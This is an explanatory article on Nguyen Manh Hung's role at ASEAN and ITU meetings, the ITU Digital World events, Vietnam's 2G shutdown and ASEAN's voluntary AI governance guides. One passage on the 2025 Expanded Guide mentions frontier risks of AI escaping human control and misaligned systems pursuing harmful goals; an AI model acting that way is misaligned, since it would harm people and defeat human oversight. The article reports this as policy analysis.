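# Nguyen Manh Hung in ASEAN and ITU forums on digital and AI governance

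## Hung's posts, and what ASEAN and ITU meetings can decide

Nguyen Manh Hung was the minister in charge of Vietnam's digital policy from 2018 until April 2026. He spoke for Vietnam at meetings of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional body that decides by consensus, and at events of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. Ministers discuss artificial intelligence (AI) at both, and at ASEAN they also agree on texts about it, but no host or chair can impose a rule on another government. Hung could therefore influence AI policy abroad only by persuading other governments or through the drafting that officials do before ministers arrive.

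### From Viettel to the ministry

Hung came to politics from Viettel, the Vietnamese military's telecoms and defence company. He became its general director on 1 March 2014 and also its chairman on 14 June 2018. *New Secretary of MIC Party Committee named*, Quang Minh's admiring profile on the government's news site, linked Hung's success to a strategy of taking phone service to the countryside. By then Viettel had networks in 10 countries and, by its own count, more than 90 million customers.

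In July 2018, within weeks of that promotion, the prime minister made him acting minister of information and communications. The National Assembly confirmed him on 24 October with 95.05% approval, according to the ministry's *Minister of Information and Communications officially named* (2018).

On 18 February 2025 the National Assembly appointed Hung to his second post, minister of science and technology, at the head of a new ministry that merged his old one with the previous science ministry. The new ministry had 26 departments, 16 fewer than the two had had between them, according to *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), published by Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology. Hung lost oversight of the media and publishing, which went to the culture ministry. He gained responsibility for research policy and for carrying out Resolution 57, the Communist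 Party leadership's December 2024 plan for science, innovation and digital transformation. "Digital transformation" is Hung's usual term for rebuilding government, business and daily life around digital technology, rather than adding computers to old procedures. He said of the resolution that managers should set objectives and leave the methods to professionals.

Hung left office in April 2026. On 8 April the National Assembly approved a list of ministers that included his successor, Vu Hai Quan, as Phạm (2026) reported in *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister of Science and Technology*. Quan had been Hung's standing deputy since September 2025 and had earlier run an AI laboratory at a university in Ho Chi Minh City. Hung handed over to him the next day, after nearly eight years as a minister, according to Hoang (2026) in *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science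 and Technology*.

### How ASEAN's digital ministers decide

The ministers responsible for digital technology in ASEAN's member states meet once a year at the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN). Around the same dates, they consult outside partners, including China, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States and the ITU. According to ASEAN's directory *Major Sectoral Bodies/Committees*, the meeting began in July 2001 as the Telecommunications and Information Technology Ministers Meeting (TELMIN), and in October 2019 the ministers agreed to rename it because their work had spread from telecoms to everything digital. The numbering restarted with the new name, so the January 2021 meeting was called the "1st ADGMIN".

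Member states take turns as host, as Cambodia's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications explained in *Minister Vandeth Chea Participates in 1st ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2021). They follow English alphabetical order, from Malaysia in 2021 through Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand to Vietnam, with Brunei due in January 2027. The vice-chair each year comes from the country that will host the next meeting. Hung was vice-chair in Bangkok in January 2025 and chair in Hanoi in January 2026 because Vietnam's turn had come, so neither title is evidence of his standing among the other ministers.

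Officials below the ministers do most of the work. Directors-general from the national ministries form a body of senior officials (ADGSOM), which coordinates with a council of telecoms regulators, and working groups staffed by directors sit beneath both. At the 2024 meeting in Singapore, the senior officials met on 30 and 31 January, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information in *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024), and the ministers met on 1 and 2 February. The joint media statement, the agreed text in which ASEAN (2024) recorded the ministers' decisions, is stamped "endorsed as of 31 January". (The stamp gives the year as 2023, an obvious slip.) The drafters had already written that a guide to data contracts "was launched during the present meeting", so a minister's speech on 1 February would probably have come too late to change the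 statement.

Consensus also limits what a chair can do. Every member government has to agree to a text, so officials settle in advance on wording that the most reluctant one will accept. A chair has some room to choose a theme and press for a topic, but cannot outvote anyone.

The results of these meetings are not binding, so a government that wants enforceable rules on AI has to write them into its own law. In the Hanoi statement of January 2026, ASEAN (2026) described recommendations from a dialogue with industry about AI as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each country could choose according to its own priorities, institutions and technical level. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the ministers endorsed in February 2024, is also voluntary. ASEAN had also adopted the United Nations' 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace.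 Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who chaired the 2024 meeting, acknowledged in her speech there that these norms were non-binding, but argued that members had shown they were serious by working out how to apply them (Teo, 2024).

The meetings do make some decisions. The ministers approved 17 projects for 2026, after 82 under the plan for 2021 to 2025, and some of these draw on a common ASEAN fund. They also agree yearly work plans with outside partners and back new working groups, including one on AI governance that they welcomed in 2024. These groups continue to meet after the ministers' meetings end. A minister promoting an idea probably gains more from a funded project or a place on a working group's agenda than from a well-received speech.

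### What the ITU's events are for

The ITU's member governments make binding rules at the World Radiocommunication Conference, where they revise the treaty that governs the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. In ITU study groups, experts from governments and companies draft technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. A separate branch of the ITU helps poorer countries build networks.

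The ITU events where Hung appeared are separate from the organisation's decision-making. The ITU has run trade fairs with conferences attached since 1971, as it noted when advertising the edition planned for Hanoi. The September 2019 programme in Budapest, which ITU (2019) set out in a press release, is typical. Countries and companies showed their products in national pavilions, small firms pitched to investors and competed for awards, and ministers held three roundtables. Some sessions dealt with radio spectrum, on which the ITU does make binding rules, but these were a chance to talk before the radiocommunication conference later that year, where the decisions would be made.

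Vietnam next hosted this event, which changed its name from Telecom World to Digital World and moved largely online because of the pandemic. Before the 2020 edition, Vietnam's Ministry of Information and Communications announced in *Many countries to attend ministerial roundtables at IDW 2020* (2020) that the host minister and the ITU's secretary-general would chair the ministers' discussions together. His ministry also co-organised the event, which presumably gave it some influence over the programme. A host in that position gets an audience and can open and close the discussion, but there is no treaty or standard for him to vote on.

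### Where the record places Hung

These are the ASEAN and ITU meetings from 2019 to 2026 at which documents put Hung in attendance, together with two Vietnamese events aimed at ASEAN:

- **9 September 2019, Budapest.** Hung spoke at the opening of ITU Telecom World as minister of the next host country. The full text survives as ITU's *Speech of Minister of Information and Communications of Vietnam* (2019).
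- **20–22 October 2020, online.** He took part in the opening of ITU's Virtual Digital World, according to ITU (2020).
- **2021, largely online.** He spoke for the host country at the opening of ITU Digital World, as ITU (2021) reported, and opened the first ministerial roundtable, for which the ITU thanked him in a later account. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) has a report of his closing speech on 14 October.
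- **October 2022, Hanoi.** He called for digital partnerships between Vietnam and its neighbours at the first Vietnam International Digital Week, an event covered in Hanoi Times' *Vietnam wishes to partner with countries for digital One ASEAN* (2022).
- **23 April 2024.** He addressed the ASEAN Future Forum, an initiative of Vietnam's prime minister. His ministry published the text as *Speech by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung at Plenary 1- ASEAN Future Forum* (2024).
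- **16–17 January 2025, Bangkok.** He was vice-chair of the 5th ADGMIN, in the joint statement from ASEAN (2025).
- **15–16 January 2026, Hanoi.** He chaired the 6th ADGMIN. Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh also addressed the conference, as reported in VietnamPlus' *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*.

This list omits the earlier ministers' meetings because deputy ministers represented Vietnam at two of them. The party newspaper Nhan Dan reported that Nguyen Thanh Hung, a different man from Nguyen Manh Hung, led the delegation to the last TELMIN in October 2019. For the 1st ADGMIN in January 2021, the list of ministers attached to the joint statement (ASEAN, 2021) includes Deputy Minister Phan Tam for Vietnam.

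The statements from the next three meetings, ASEAN (2022), ASEAN (2023) and the 2024 statement from Singapore, name only the chair and vice-chair, so they do not show whether Hung attended. This gap matters most for 2024, the year of the AI guide. His documented participation in ADGMIN begins in January 2025, more than six years after he became a minister.

### Speeches, news reports and joint statements

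Of the surviving documents, full speech texts are the best evidence of what Hung himself argued, because press releases can omit important points. The ITU's release on the Budapest opening quoted Hung on telecoms becoming the infrastructure of a digital world, and the quotation is close to the published text. But the release left out his announcement that Vietnam would publish a national strategy for digital transformation that year, which was arguably the most concrete thing he had to offer. The ITU had no reason to slant his words, but it had to cover the whole ceremony and so made cuts.

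Complete texts also show what Hung left out. At the Future Forum in April 2024, he called digital transformation an institutional revolution more than a technological one and urged ASEAN's members to develop a shared "Digital Institutional Framework". He gave AI two general sentences, about opportunities, challenges and the importance of deciding how to regulate it. He did not mention the AI guide, which was then less than three months old.

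Reports by his ministry or by Vietnamese news outlets need more care, because they focus on Vietnam's part in international meetings. For example, VietNamNet's *Vietnam strengthens digital cooperation at ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025) reports that in Bangkok Hung argued for open-source AI (models whose developers publish the weights or code for others to use and change) and for bolder use of regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials of a new product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. He also wanted operators to shut down their 2G networks so that every mobile user could get online. This account of his proposals is useful, and there is little reason to doubt it, but the article doesn't report how the other ministers responded, and it ends by crediting Hung's participation with raising Vietnam's reputation.

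Every government accepted the wording of a joint statement, so it is the best source for what a meeting decided. The choice of verb matters because, by diplomatic custom, ministers who "note" a project commit themselves to less than ministers who "endorse" or "adopt" one. But the subject of nearly every sentence is "the Meeting", and the drafters do not record who proposed a line, who resisted it or who gave way.

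ASEAN's officials were using Hung's favourite term, "digital transformation", with or without him, so its appearance in both his speeches and the statements doesn't show his influence. The term was in the theme of the 2019 meeting in Laos, where the other Hung led the delegation. It was also in the joint statement of January 2021, when Phan Tam represented Vietnam, and in the title of the declaration from Myanmar's meeting a year later.

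Better evidence of influence would be a dated proposal by Hung that was new to the organisation and a later decision adopting it, especially if someone outside the Vietnamese government credited him. The renaming of the ITU event comes close. Houlin Zhao, then the ITU's secretary-general, seems to have attributed it to Hung's suggestion, but the interview, *ITU Secretary General Houlin Zhao*, comes from the website of Hung's own ministry.

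## Vietnam as host of ITU Digital World 2021

The ITU's first Telecom fair opened in Geneva in 1971 under the slogan "A message to the 21st century". The series still had "Telecom" in its title in 2019, when Hung asked the ITU to rename it as Vietnam prepared to host the next edition. The ITU agreed, and Hung hosted the event twice under the new name.

### From Telecom World to Digital World

In his Budapest speech of September 2019, which the ITU published, Hung spoke of making "a new telecom world – a digital world". But he also invited the audience to "the next ITU Telecom World", so he doesn't seem to have used the speech to propose renaming the event. Vietnam made that proposal during the Budapest event, according to *ITU Digital World 2020* (2020), an article in the ministry's magazine, Tạp chí TT&TT. Hung's deputy Phan Tam announced the new name to the press on 19 December.

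Hung argued that telecoms, information technology and digital technology had merged, so a fair about telecoms alone was now too narrow. At the 2020 opening, he added that digital technology would drive the world's development and that the annual event should promote it, according to VietNamNet's *ITU Digital World 2020 leaves meaningful messages about a new world* (2020).

The best evidence that the name came from Vietnam is a report by Zhao, the ITU's secretary-general. He wrote it for the ITU's council of member governments, so he had no Vietnamese audience to please. According to the report, the event had its new title "at the specific request of the Host Country" and with his agreement (ITU, 2021). Zhao credited the country there rather than the minister, but he credited Hung by name in VietNamNet's *ITU Digital World* (2021) and on the ministry's website.

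In October 2021 Hung offered evidence that the change was working. The number of ministers and industry leaders attending had tripled since the previous year, he said, and he put this down to the same merging of technologies, according to ITU's *Viet Nam commits to national, regional digital transformation* (2021). The ITU's own counts, which it gave its council in the 2021 report and in a later one, ITU (2022), show much less growth:

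| | 2020 | 2021 (by November) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 83 | 155 |
| of whom ministers | 27 | 31 |
| of whom regulators | 13 | 12 |
| Ministerial roundtables | 3 | 5 |
| Forum sessions | 3 | 9 |
| Exhibitors | more than 150 | 124 |
| National pavilions | 10 | 5 |

Vietnamese news reports don't support him on ministers either. VietNamNet counted 30 ministers and 20 deputies in 2020. VietnamPlus' *Digital World 2021 promote cooperation for people's interests* (2021) lists 32 ministers and eight deputies for 2021, so the combined total fell from 50 to 40. If attendance did triple, the increase must have been among company executives.

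### The 2021 event

Vietnam had planned to host the event in person in Hanoi in September 2020. Because of Covid-19, the organisers held that year's edition online and postponed the in-person event to October 2021, but it too had to move online. Zhao still travelled to Hanoi for the opening ceremony on 12 October, where Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh also spoke.

Five ministerial roundtables followed over three days. The first, on 12 October, was about the cost of getting online. Nigeria's minister said his country had cut or abolished the fees its states charged for laying cables. The two sessions on 13 October dealt with infrastructure and the government's role in building it, and the two on 14 October with public services and online content. Forum sessions ran from September to December, on subjects including digital skills, privacy and the industry's environmental footprint. An awards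 ceremony for small firms closed the programme on 1 December.

All three roundtable themes included the phrase "digital transformation". Phan Tam told VietNamNet that the subject had never come up at the ITU's earlier ministerial conferences. Partner organisations had, however, run sessions on it at the 2019 event in Budapest. He also said that Vietnam would put its own problems with digital transformation to the ministers and learn from their answers. If he was right about the earlier conferences, Vietnam may have used its position as host to shift the agenda, which would matter more than the event's new title. But by 2021 the pandemic had also given every government a reason to discuss digital transformation.

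Vietnam was responsible for organising the exhibition, and Vietnamese companies prepared the technology. In 2020, Viettel, Hung's former company, had built the online platform in a month. Visitors could tour pavilions from Vietnam, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Laos, as well as company booths.

The largest participation figures come from Vietnamese sources. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology reported in *Together, ITU member countries can help to digitally connect everyone by 2030* (2021) that the conferences drew 2,400 delegates from 160 countries and the exhibition drew 160,000 visitors in three days. Hanoi Times' *Successful digitalization requires changes in mindset* (2021) gives an estimate of 2,380 delegates from 159 countries. The ITU gave its council no totals for delegates or visitors. The 160,000 visitors may well be website visits rather than individual people.

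### Hung's opening speech

Hung spoke twice on 12 October, at the ceremony and then at the start of the first roundtable. The second speech has the fuller argument, and its complete text is online as *Speech of H.E. Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2022).

He began by arguing that poorer countries can change faster because they have "less to replace, less to remove". His example was mobile money in Kenya and other African countries. The example works for payments but is harder to extend to networks, because a country with little to replace also has little to build on. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, made this point at the next day's roundtable, as summarised in ITU's *Ministerial Roundtable* (2021). He said that what works in African cities can't simply be repeated in the countryside, where incomes are lower, distances are longer and supporting infrastructure is missing.

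Hung then said that digital transformation is a change of mindset as well as technology, and that institutions and regulation are "more essential", the claim he has made most often since. He argued that governments should therefore work on rules that make new things possible. He suggested regulatory sandboxes for trying out disruptive ideas, an approach he later applied to AI. In 2021 he gave sandboxes one sentence and did not say which products should qualify, how long a trial should last or who should pay if customers lost money.

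Hung said the success of digital transformation in a company depends mostly on the chief executive rather than the chief information officer, and in a country on the prime minister rather than the minister for information technology. He saw this as the main difference between digital transformation and merely using computers. His reasoning was presumably that a prime minister can order the health or transport ministry to change how it works, while a technology minister can't. As an example he cited Vietnam's National Committee on Digital Transformation, which the prime minister chaired, but the committee was less than three weeks old and could not yet show that the approach worked. The remark was also a compliment to the prime minister, who was the next important speaker.

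Other participants agreed that leadership should come from the top. Sri Lanka's telecoms regulator asked for it at a later session, and Digital Watch's *Ministerial Roundtables at ITU Digital World* lists, as one of the roundtables' five main conclusions, that the mindset "has to start from the top". This is close to Hung's wording and may echo his speech, but the idea was common enough that the ITU's staff could have taken it from several speakers.

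### The 5G and 2G plans

Hung said in the speech that in the first phase of 5G, each of Vietnam's four operators would cover only a quarter of the country, and its customers would roam onto the other three networks elsewhere. The operators would thus share the cost of one national network instead of building four. But each would depend on its rivals to build on time and to a decent standard, and none could win customers through better coverage.

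Hung said Vietnam "is implementing" this. The next day Huynh Quang Liem, head of the state-owned operator VNPT, gave the roundtable a more modest account, saying his company was running 5G trials that included network sharing, with the ministry's support. It is unclear whether the operators ever divided the country as Hung described.

Hung said that Vietnam would switch off its 2G network in 2023, and that the government and operators would subsidise 4G handsets for the remaining 2G users, whom he put at less than 5%. Every mobile user would then have a phone that could go online.

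Vietnam missed the date by a wide margin. It still had more than 18 million 2G subscribers in January 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam to shut down 2G mobile network from Oct 16*. That number would be less than 5% of the total only if Vietnam, a country of about 100 million people, had over 360 million mobile subscriptions.

By April 2024, Hung was saying that the 2G switch-off would start that September. The month was chosen because the operators' service and frequency licences expired on 15 September, according to Lao Dong's *Telecommunications market before 2G shutdown* (2024). On 13 September, after Typhoon Yagi struck, the ministry postponed the shutdown by a month so that people in flooded areas could keep using their phones. Operators were to stop serving 2G-only phones from midnight on 16 October 2024, according to VietNamNet (2024).

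Even then, 2G was to remain for two more years for machines that communicate over it, offshore platforms, and the Spratly and Paracel islands, according to Developing Telecoms' *Vietnam delays 2G shutoff in wake of Super Typhoon Yagi*.

Still, Hung's ministry did most of what he had promised, at least nine months late. Only about 700,000 2G subscribers remained by 10 October 2024, so more than 17 million had moved off 2G since January. Operators had offered discounts on 4G phones and free data. The expiring licences probably helped too, because they gave the companies a binding deadline. When Hung urged ASEAN's ministers in Bangkok to shut down 2G three months later, he could cite Vietnam's own shutdown. But the example also weakens his opening argument, because Vietnam did have old technology to remove, and removing it took longer than he expected.

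### The closing speech, and the absence of AI

On 14 October, Hung closed the roundtables by discussing the goal of connecting everyone in the world by 2030. Nearly half the world's population was still offline. He called the task "almost an impossible mission", but thought governments could manage it if they worked with one another and with the industry. He said one country's success or failure could be useful to others, and that the ITU should spread what worked, encourage investment and lead global initiatives.

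Sharing lessons costs little and might make infrastructure less expensive, but it doesn't pay for masts in places where operators lose money. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who then ran the ITU's development branch, had told ministers the day before that infrastructure alone would cost about $428 billion, more than governments or operators could bear by themselves. The ministry's report of Hung's speech contains no proposal for raising that money.

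Hung did not mention AI in his roundtable speech. In the closing speech, as Hanoi Times reported it, he named AI once, in a list with cloud computing, big data and connected devices. None of the five conclusions from the roundtables is about AI. In the ITU's session summaries, ministers mentioned AI as a tool. Iran was using it to check the identity of people logging in to government services, and Mongolia was using it to tailor services to each citizen. No minister in those summaries proposed rules for AI.

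AI policy was already a subject at these events; the 2019 forum in Budapest, for example, had a session on reducing gender bias in AI. In 2021, however, the ministers focused mainly on who had a connection and who could afford one. Hung's general views on regulation from that week are relevant to his later AI policy, but he had not yet applied them to AI.

### Zhao's praise and the end of the series

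Zhao called Vietnam "a great model for the region and the world" in ITU's *Seize the moment* (2021), and he told Hung that other members should learn from Vietnam's use of its own technology. Hosts usually receive such praise. When Hungary agreed to host the 2019 event, Zhao praised its "thriving ICT sector" and called Budapest an exceptional location, according to DevelopmentAid's *Hungary and ITU sign agreement on hosting of ITU Telecom World 2019*. His praise of the country is therefore weak evidence that the ITU or its members adopted anything from Vietnam.

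Hung made three proposals when he met Zhao on 13 October, according to VietNamNet's *Tổng thư ký ITU*. He wanted the ITU to take up questions beyond technology, such as national sovereignty in digital space and the responsibilities of large technology companies. He suggested that each of the 193 member countries try out one initiative a year at its own expense, so that the ITU could spread the successful ones. He also proposed renaming the ITU the International Digital Union. Zhao praised the ideas in general and agreed that the role of big technology companies concerned the ITU. He had been able to approve a new title for a trade fair, but the ITU's name was up to its member countries, and he said only that they could discuss it.

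Hung also told Zhao that he would like to host the fair again in 2022. The ITU had been looking for a host since January 2021, advertising the event under its old name, "ITU Telecom World 2022". By the end of March 2022 the event had no confirmed host or budget, and ITU management froze it.

The series was already in doubt when Hung made his proposal. In 2018 the ITU's members had ordered an outside review of the series' strategy and finances, and the consultants began work in August 2019. In October 2022, at their conference in Bucharest, the members repealed the resolution on Telecom events and agreed to move the rest of the exhibition fund into a fund for development projects, according to ITU's *Minutes of the Sixteenth Plenary Meeting* (2022). Vietnam's two editions were the only ones to carry the name Digital World.

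## The ASEAN AI Guide of 2024 and its 2025 supplement

ASEAN's digital plan for 2021 to 2025 called for regional guidance on AI governance and ethics. Officials produced the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the ministers endorsed at the 4th ADGMIN in Singapore and launched on 2 February 2024. In the joint statement, ASEAN described it as a "practical and implementable tool" for companies deploying AI.

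### What the guide contains

ASEAN wrote the guide mainly for companies and public bodies that build AI systems ("developers") or use them ("deployers"). It has separate chapters for governments. The guide covers "traditional" AI, which recommends, filters or predicts, and leaves out military uses. It includes only a few pages on the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and a recommendation to write more about it, although ChatGPT was already more than a year old when the guide came out.

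The guide's seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Few governments would object to these, so the practical advice matters more. Under transparency, for example, an online shop should tell customers that it uses their purchase history to decide what to show them. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its decisions, the company can keep an audit trail and test whether the same inputs always give the same result. A biased system could pass that test, so the guide's separate advice to test for bias is important.

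The rest of the advice to organisations has four components:

- **Internal governance:** who in the organisation answers for AI. Singapore's government, for example, let its teams experiment freely with language models but made them get central approval before outside testing and again before release.
- **Human involvement:** how much of a decision to leave to the machine.
- **Operations:** how to choose data, test a model and keep monitoring it after release.
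- **Communication:** telling people when they are dealing with AI, and giving them a way to complain or ask a human to review a decision.

### Choosing how much to leave to the machine

Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients are likely to have a cardiac arrest. Under ASEAN's method, the hospital first states its purpose, which is to spot patients in danger sooner. It then estimates how severe the harm from a mistake would be and how likely that harm is. A missed warning could kill someone, so the severity is high. Suppose tests show that the software rarely misses a case, so the probability of harm is low. The software still counts as high-risk, because that category includes any system with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm.

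Next, the hospital considers whether a person can realistically take part in each decision. Nobody could approve every high-speed financial trade, but a doctor can examine a patient after a warning if it comes early enough. The hospital should therefore keep a "human in the loop", an arrangement in which the software advises and the doctor decides. With a "human over the loop", the system would act by itself while someone watched and could step in, like the driver of a partly self-driving car. With a "human out of the loop", the system would act without any such override. The Guide's example is a system that recommends products to shoppers.

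The doctor also has to be able to judge the advice, so the software should show which factors, such as age or blood pressure, contributed most to a warning. The drafters noted that people who get used to a system being right may start approving its output without checking it. Better software could make this problem worse, because its mistakes would be rarer and easier to miss.

Under this method, no combination of severity and probability falls in the "medium" category, because low severity with low probability means minimal risk and the "and/or" makes every other combination high-risk. ASEAN also lets each organisation define harm and calculate its probability, so a company that wants to automate a decision can rate the harm as low.

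A company that completes the risk assessment template at the back of the guide at least has to write down its reasons. The template is adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator. The company answers questions about its purpose and each of the four components, including whether the benefits outweigh the costs and how staff could take control of a safety-critical system. An auditor could check the answers later, but the guide does not require anyone to complete the template or show it to a regulator.

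ASEAN recommended that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools for checking AI systems, and teach citizens about the technology's effects. None of these steps requires an AI law. At the regional level, it recommended setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting the guide for generative AI, and collecting examples of how organisations had applied the guide. ASEAN formed the working group in March 2024 and finished the generative AI supplement in January 2025.

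### Vietnam's part in the 2024 guide

Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), led the development of the guide and now chairs the working group, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information put AI governance first among the priorities it announced for the meeting.

IMDA consulted the other member states, outside partners and companies, and the guide's conclusion credits all the member states with developing it together. Vietnam therefore probably had a chance to comment, and it accepted the final text, but it is unknown whether its officials changed anything. Three of the guide's six case studies are from Singapore and none is from Vietnam, though its list of privacy laws includes Vietnam's 2023 decree on personal data. In the joint statement, ASEAN mentioned Vietnam as the host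 of a workshop on mobile roaming and a conference on 5G, both in December 2023, but not in connection with AI.

It is also unclear who led Vietnam's delegation. The Star's *Brunei's digital initiatives outlined at regional meet* (2024) names Brunei's minister as a participant. RNK's *Minister of Posts and Telecommunications attends the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2024), a Cambodian report, names Cambodia's minister and adds that "the Ministers of ASEAN Member States" attended. Read literally, that would include Hung, but reporters often use such phrases loosely, and Vietnam had sent a deputy minister to the 2021 meeting. No known document shows whether Hung attended or spoke, and there is no basis for crediting him with a role in drafting the guide.

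In January 2026 Hung told Singaporean minister Josephine Teo that Vietnam was ready to support her country "in its role in leading ASEAN's efforts in AI", according to People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam, Singapore eye stronger cooperation in 5G, AI governance*.

### A "Digital Institutional Framework"

Nguyen Manh Hung's speech at the ASEAN Future Forum on 23 April 2024 dealt with institutions, infrastructure and skills. It mentioned AI briefly and did not mention the guide. On institutions, he argued that countries should rewrite their laws to recognise and protect digital businesses. He said digital law was becoming more complex, so ASEAN's members should share their experience and work together on the "Digital Institutional Framework".

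Hung's silence about the guide doesn't necessarily mean that he disliked it. The guide advises organisations on how to behave under their country's existing laws, whereas Hung wanted governments to change the laws. Someone could reasonably want both, because a company that follows the guide perfectly may still be unable to sell a new product that the law doesn't recognise.

Hung did not explain whether his framework would be a treaty, a model law or a set of principles, or who would write it. He also left out the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ASEAN's governments had been negotiating since 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2025, so his audience could not have known what his framework would add to it. He did not mention ASEAN's month-old working group on AI either, though it would have been an obvious place to develop the part about AI.

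He was more specific about infrastructure and skills. Vietnam was holding yearly ASEAN conferences on 5G and cloud computing and working with neighbours on submarine cables. He also offered to share Vietnam's experience of "digital teams", which teach basic digital skills in local communities.

### The Expanded Guide

The working group's supplement on generative AI came out on 17 January 2025, during the 5th ADGMIN in Bangkok. ASEAN (2025) wrote this Expanded Guide for policymakers, and its recommendations are for ASEAN as a region rather than for individual governments. It covers the six risks that the 2024 guide had listed:

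- **Mistakes and anthropomorphism:** a system can give wrong medical advice in fluent, human-sounding language.
- **Inaccuracy and disinformation:** false claims can spread widely and weaken trust in reliable sources.
- **Deepfakes and fraud:** criminals can imitate real people or write convincing phishing emails.
- **Intellectual property:** developers may train on copyrighted work without a legal basis, or a system's output may be too close to an existing work.
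- **Privacy and confidentiality:** models sometimes reproduce personal data from their training, and employees may type company secrets into them.
- **Bias:** models can repeat stereotypes from their training data.

The recommendations cover nine areas: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance (showing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. Accountability is difficult because several companies may contribute to one product. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and gives a customer bad advice, either company might blame the other. ASEAN suggested borrowing from cloud computing, where providers and customers agree in advance who is responsible for what. However, it proposed only to organise discussions that might lead to a voluntary framework, so the bank's customer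 would still have to rely on national law.

The supplement also has a page on longer-term "frontier" risks, including help with making weapons, the loss of human control over AI, and misalignment, where autonomous systems pursue goals in ways that harm people. It reports a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not escape human control, and it recommends further study. ASEAN's leaders established an ASEAN AI Safety Network in October 2025.

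Vietnam is more visible in the 2025 supplement than in the 2024 guide. One of the supplement's four detailed case studies is PhoGPT, an open-source language model from the Vietnamese company VinAI. The company trained it on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese because popular models performed poorly in the language. The case study shows that the drafters were interested in Vietnamese work on AI, but it is not evidence that Hung or his ministry proposed including it.

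### Hung's proposals in Bangkok

Hung attended this meeting as vice-chair. According to VietNamNet, his proposals followed the meeting's three themes of security, innovation and inclusion, and he presented open-source AI as a matter of security. He made the same case for Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from compatible parts made by different suppliers.

VietNamNet doesn't give his reasoning. Presumably, he thought that governments could inspect open technology and would depend less on a few foreign suppliers. The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about inspection. In the 2024 guide, ASEAN had warned that people who use open-source systems may not know what data went into them. A developer of facial recognition, for example, might not know whether a model had learned from faces like those of its users. Developers also can't recall a published model if someone finds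 a dangerous use for it.

Vietnam also had a commercial interest in Open RAN, because a new manufacturer can sell to more operators if they don't have to buy a whole network from one company. By January 2026, People's Army Newspaper reported, Hung had told Teo that Vietnam made its own 5G base stations and core networks, and had asked for Singapore's support.

Hung called for regulating service providers and digital platforms in response to online fraud. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN members agree to build safe digital environment* reported that, according to Thailand's minister, who chaired the meeting, participants agreed that fraud and call-centre gangs were urgent problems. Hung also wanted to teach people to recognise fraud, but duties on platforms could do more, since a platform can remove a fake advertisement for all its users at once.

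To encourage innovation, he asked governments to be bolder with regulatory sandboxes and to create markets for digital products by buying more of them. Government contracts can keep a young company in business while private customers hesitate, but officials may buy products that nobody needs.

Most of these ideas were already present in ASEAN's work:

| Hung's proposal | In ASEAN's earlier work | In the Bangkok joint statement |
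|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | The 2024 guide suggested that governments develop free open-source AI platforms | No |
| Open RAN | ASEAN and Japan planned a symposium on it for 2023 | Only in a review of work with Japan |
| Duties on platforms | A working group on online scams, from 2024 | Recommendations on scams, but no duties on platforms |
| Sandboxes | The 2024 guide suggested them for AI researchers | No |
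| Government purchasing | The 2024 guide encouraged public bodies to use AI | No |

In that joint statement, ASEAN (2025) welcomed the Expanded Guide and the working group, and invited ASEAN's other ministerial bodies to work with the digital officials on AI. The working group had finished the Expanded Guide before the meeting, so Hung's remarks there cannot have shaped it. He may have raised some of these ideas earlier through his officials, but neither the statement nor VietNamNet's report contains evidence of that.

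### Can voluntary rules work?

Both guides are voluntary. *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025), a Jakarta Post report, described the supplement's recommendations as a useful starting point for alignment among ASEAN's members. The main criticism is that the guides will achieve nothing unless governments and companies use them. Companies can ignore them without penalty, and those that are already careful may be doing most of what the guides recommend.

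The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) cites both guides, among other texts, as background to the two sides' cooperation on AI. ASEAN's foreign ministers acknowledged the working group's progress in July 2025, but according to The Sun's *ASEAN ministers praise digital progress in 5G, AI and cybersecurity*, they described the Expanded Guide as unfinished, although it had been launched six months earlier. These diplomatic references do not show that any company has changed how it builds or buys AI.

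The case studies in the 2024 guide are not evidence of uptake either, because they describe what organisations were doing before ASEAN published it. Some are also weak examples of good governance. The case of the Indonesian company Gojek is used to illustrate communication with the public, but its "implicit feedback" is data on how customers respond to promotions. Better evidence of uptake would be the number of companies that had completed the risk assessment, and whether any had changed or abandoned a system as a result. Fong (2024) addressed the question of the guide's use within months of its launch, in *From Paper to Practice*, a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore.

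Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that ten such unequal economies could not have agreed on binding rules. Singapore had published the second edition of its AI governance framework by January 2020, whereas Vietnam issued its decree on personal data only in 2023. A strict regional rule would have required regulators that some countries did not have, and because ASEAN decides by consensus, any member could have blocked it. Such talks can also be slow. Governments were still negotiating the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in January 2025, more than a year after they began.

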